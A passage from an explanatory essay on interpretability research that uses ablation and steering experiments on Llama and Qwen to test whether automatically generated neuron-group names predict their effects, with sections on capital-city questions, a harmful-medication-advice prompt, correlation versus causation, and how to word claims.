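| Group set to zero | "Austin" | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | |
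| "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% | "Oklahoma" 22.1%, "Atlanta" 11.8% |
| "capital city first token" | at most 0.2% | "Texas" 93.4%, "Oklahoma" 3.2% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | 98.4% | "Texas" 1.2% |

Llama's alternative answers are better evidence for the cluster names than the fall in "Austin", which general damage could also have caused. Without the "Dallas Texas" neurons, Llama still mostly answers with capitals, such as "Atlanta" and "Oklahoma", the first token of Oklahoma City. It seems to have partly lost the information about which state the question concerns. Without the "capital city" neurons, it gives the right state instead of the capital. Identifying the state and finding its capital therefore fail separately, as the cluster names imply.

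The rise to 98.4% more than doubles the odds of "Austin", from about 28 to 1 to about 62 to 1. However, of the 11 suppressing groups in the circuit, this was the one whose removal raised the probability of "Austin" the most. Removing any one of four others raised it by 0.4 points, removing any of another three made no difference, and removing any of the last three lowered it slightly.

Arora and colleagues repeated the ablations on questions whose answers are Sacramento and Atlanta. ADAG had used these questions to form the groups, so they aren't entirely new cases. Removing the "capital city" group again made Llama name the state, with "California" at 87.1% and "Georgia" at 96.5%. The group's name clearly fits more than the Dallas question.

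The suppressing group, "not[southern capitals]", did worse. Even without any changes, Llama tends to answer the Atlanta question incorrectly with "Georgia". Removing the group should have made "Atlanta" more likely, but the probability of "Atlanta" fell to 26.6% and the probability of "Georgia" rose to 72.3%. The unsteered probabilities are probably about 34% and 63%, because removing several apparently irrelevant groups gives those values.

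ADAG's longer description of this group explains the result better than its name does. According to the description, the group suppresses state names, including "Georgia", as well as capitals. The summarizer left the state names out of the group's name, but they affected the result. Probabilities can also hide part of the effect, because they must add up to 100%. The logit, or raw score, for "Atlanta" may have risen, but by less than the logit for "Georgia", so a test like this should report logits too.

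The groups for individual states are less consistent than the Dallas result suggests. Removing the "Los Angeles California" group lowered "Sacramento" only from roughly 93% to 89.1%. Patel and colleagues' tests on 100 questions are reassuring because the effects usually went in the predicted direction, whether or not the model had initially answered correctly.

Qwen3-32B, a larger model, gives "Austin" a probability of almost 100%, but removing a group called "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced that to 1.0%. The ablation confirmed that the neurons matter and showed that their name was wrong, since Austin doesn't begin with S and has nothing to do with Sacramento. In their text, Arora and colleagues describe the group as a broad one for capitals, which fits the result much better.

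### Names that failed on medical advice

The second study uses a prompt about medication that Llama sometimes answers with dangerous advice. Arora and colleagues traced the neurons involved across about 150 variants of the prompt, and ADAG sorted those neurons into 20 groups. The researchers then returned to the original prompt, multiplied each group's activations by zero or by two at every token, and generated 50 responses per condition. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each response was harmful and whether it was coherent.

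Without steering, 28% ± 6 of the responses were harmful. An earlier Transluce study reported 5.5% for the same prompt with a different judge, so the comparisons between conditions are more informative than the absolute rates. The correlation in this table is between a group's attribution on each variant and how often that variant led to harmful advice.

| Group | Correlation with harm | Harmful when zeroed | Harmful when doubled |
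|---|---|---|---|
| "pills safety redirect" | −0.70 | 88% ± 5 | 20% ± 5 |
| "ridiculous-to-introductory" | +0.71 | 12% ± 4 | 90% ± 5 |
| "urgent medication reminders" | −0.41 | 0% ± 0 | 52% ± 6 |
| "medication safety deflection" | −0.57 | 0% ± 0 | 38% ± 6 |
| "unsafe pill advice framing" | +0.24 | 56% ± 6 | 38% ± 6 |

The margins match one standard error for 50 responses, so 95% intervals would be about twice as wide. The margin of zero is misleading, because a group with no harmful responses in 50 could still have a true rate of up to about 6%. Arora and colleagues discuss three of these groups but don't check the names against the results, so the interpretation that follows is the writer's.

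"Pills safety redirect" behaves as its name suggests. Removing it raises the share of harmful responses from 28% to 88%. Doubling it lowers the share to 20%, as expected, but a drop that small could be chance. Removing it also makes 21% of responses incoherent, compared with 5% normally. Even if the judge counted all of those as harmful, at least 67% of responses would be both harmful and coherent, so damage to the model can't explain the result.

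The "ridiculous-to-introductory" group has the most consistent effect of the five, but a user skimming the names for a cause would probably have passed over it because its name doesn't suggest harm. Its neurons respond to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt, and the harmful rate rises from 12% when they are silent to 90% when their activations are doubled.

If "medication safety deflection" means steering the conversation towards safety, removing it should increase the harmful rate. Instead, the rate falls to 0%. The name could also mean deflecting concerns about safety, which would fit the result, but choosing that meaning after the experiment doesn't make the name predictive.

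Removing the "Unsafe pill advice framing" group should reduce harm, but it doubles the harm rate from 28% to 56%. This failure is less certain than the previous one because testing 20 groups at two strengths gives 40 comparisons, and one gap this large could plausibly occur by chance. Doubling the group's activity gives a rate of 38%, but reliably distinguishing that from 28% would take about 350 responses per condition.

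Removing the "urgent medication reminders" group also brings the harmful rate to 0%. In their text, Arora and colleagues call this group "medical pronouns" and suggest that it is responsible for general instruction-following, since it acts mainly at the last token before the response. That's reasonable, because a model that doesn't follow the request won't give the harmful advice. But neither name refers to following instructions. A simple test would be to zero the group on a harmless request, such as one for a recipe, and see whether Llama still complies.

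### Correlation and effect in opposite directions

In the last three rows of the table, the correlation suggests the wrong effect. For example, "medication safety deflection" is stronger on prompts that lead to less harm, yet removing it eliminates the harmful answers.

This can happen when the group varies together with something else that affects the answer. Suppose $g$ is the strength of the group on a prompt, $s$ is the strength of the model's other safety processing, and the tendency to give harmful advice is

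$$h = g - 3s.$$

Prompts that mention pills more prominently might increase both $g$ and $s$. If each has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.8, then

$$\text{corr}(g, h) = \frac{1 - 3 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{1 + 9 - 6 \times 0.8}} \approx -0.61.$$

Increasing $g$ alone increases $h$, although a reader who saw only this correlation would conclude that the group prevents harm. The correlation is misleading because the safety processing changes along with the group from prompt to prompt. Steering avoids this problem by changing the group directly. In the real case, the group might help Llama discuss medication at all, which it has to do to give either good or bad advice.

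The two measurements also cover different parts of the response. The correlation uses each group's attribution to the most likely first tokens of the response, while the steering applies at every token position. A group could make a cautious opening more likely and still contribute to harmful advice a few sentences later.

A group can also have a large effect even if its activity doesn't correlate with the model's answers. The 12 neurons that Yavuz zeroed were almost equally active on every question, so their activity couldn't have predicted much about the answers.

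The opposite case, a strong correlation without a reliable effect, seems to be common. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on interpretability research. Several agents found features that separated two sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of these features reliably steered the model without making its output degenerate or drift from the instructions. A panel built on activations alone probably contains many such themes.

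### Why an ablation can mislead

A neuron can have several functions, so removing a theme's neurons may have effects that the theme's name doesn't suggest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a Llama neuron that promotes "John" both in text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Its Transluce label doesn't mention John. If this neuron were grouped into a theme about password cracking, removing that theme could also change an answer about the Bible. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% of cases or fewer, so the problem will mostly appear when a researcher tries the same ablation on unrelated prompts.

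Interventions can also put the model into a state it never reaches by itself, and the answer may then change through a route the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, show this with a small invented example, based on an earlier argument by other researchers. A model's internal state consists of three numbers, and its output is the sum of the second and third. On prompt A the state is $(2, 0, 1)$, so the output is 1. On prompt B it is $(0, 0, 0)$, so the output is 0. The first number differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, the second could affect the output but is normally zero, and the third causes the difference in output.

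A researcher who suspects that the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ carries the relevant concept copies prompt A's value along that direction into prompt B:

$$(0,0,0) + v\,\big(v \cdot (2,0,1)\big) = (1, 1, 0).$$

The output on prompt B is now 1, as on prompt A, even though the third number, which normally produces the difference, hasn't changed. The test seems to confirm the suspicion, but the intervention moved information from the first number, which has no effect on the output, into the second, which is normally inactive. Testing the parts of the direction separately would reveal this, because changing the first number alone does nothing, and the second is zero on both prompts.

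This is a reason to multiply the activations in a neuron group, as Arora and colleagues did, instead of setting them all to a fixed high value. A fixed value can switch on neurons that had nothing to do with the original answer, while doubling leaves inactive neurons inactive. Multiplying doesn't remove the problem entirely, since twice the usual activation can still be far outside the normal range.

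An ablation that has no effect is also ambiguous, because the model may have a backup, as in the earlier example where either of two neurons could reach the cap alone. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a model's assistant persona, used steering instead of ablation because other features may carry the same information, and because the model can recover information removed at one token by reading it from another. Shone and Dunlap likewise report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If removing a theme has no effect, the researcher should try removing it at every token, along with other groups that might do the same job, before concluding that the theme is irrelevant.

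### Several explanations for the same answer

Even a successful test doesn't show that the group is the only one that could have produced the result. In an example from Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, removing an 18-neuron "Lion King" group made Qwen3-32B answer a riddle with "Simba" instead of "Scar". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 after this removal and 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers. This is good evidence that the group matters, but it doesn't show how many of the 18 neurons were necessary.

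Yavuz examined that question in three smaller models, using 12 neurons instead of 18. One prompt asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz set the selected neurons to the activations they had when the models were asked only for the main character's name, and the models' answer changed from "Scar" to "Simba". This kind of swap reversed the model's preference in 28 of 32 combinations of model and two-step question, while swapping random neurons never reversed it.

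Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the *Lion King* question, 4, 7 or 8 neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when it was higher), though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. The groups were at least fairly specific, since their effect on unrelated questions was about a tenth of the original or less. But part of the effect didn't depend on the content, because activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer.

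Other studies have found the same problem for whole circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behavior perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models. Even in an explanation with only three connections, no connection was uniquely essential.

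A researcher's choice of settings can determine the explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis of how GPT-2 small works out who received an object. All the options came from published tools. Fixed rules turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and which layers dominated. Among settings that produced a circuit, 73% of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement placed the computation mainly in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late ones. When Mahale compared only the dominant layers of circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still differed.

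These results come from one old, small model and a single task, and circuits of a given size did agree with each other more than random ones would. They are still a good reason to rerun a theme panel with a different cutoff and number of groups. If "Dallas Texas" still appears after those changes, its name deserves more trust than the name of a theme that appears only with exactly 64 groups.

### How to word the result

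Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a scale for claims that a feature plays a role in a model's computation. Evidence that features are active together is weak, and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect is moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires further controls, including tests of other routes to the same answer. A similar scale works for themes. If an intervention contradicts a theme's name, the report should replace the name with a neutral one like "group 8" and still describe the effect.

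The table uses "September 11 attacks" as an example, and each row's evidence adds to the evidence in the rows above it.

| What the evidence shows | What a report may say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The theme was active | "On this prompt, the panel showed a group of neurons with labels about September 11." | Whether the labels fit this prompt, and whether the neurons affected the answer |
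| It survived controls: random groups rarely produced such a theme, and a summarizer that hadn't seen the prompt chose the same name | "These labels share a theme that chance and the summarizer's knowledge of the prompt don't easily explain." | Whether the neurons share an ambiguity, such as responding to any 9 followed by an 11, and whether they affected the answer |
| Ablation moved the output as predicted, and ablating matched neurons didn't | "Removing these neurons made Llama choose 9.8 more often, as predicted. Removing equally active neurons did not." | Whether the effect comes from the concept in the name, and whether it occurs on other prompts |
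| The name also predicted new cases, including cases where nothing should change | "On questions of this kind, Llama's answer depends partly on these neurons, which behave as the name 'September 11 attacks' implies." | Whether other neurons could play the same role, and whether the name holds on other kinds of prompts |
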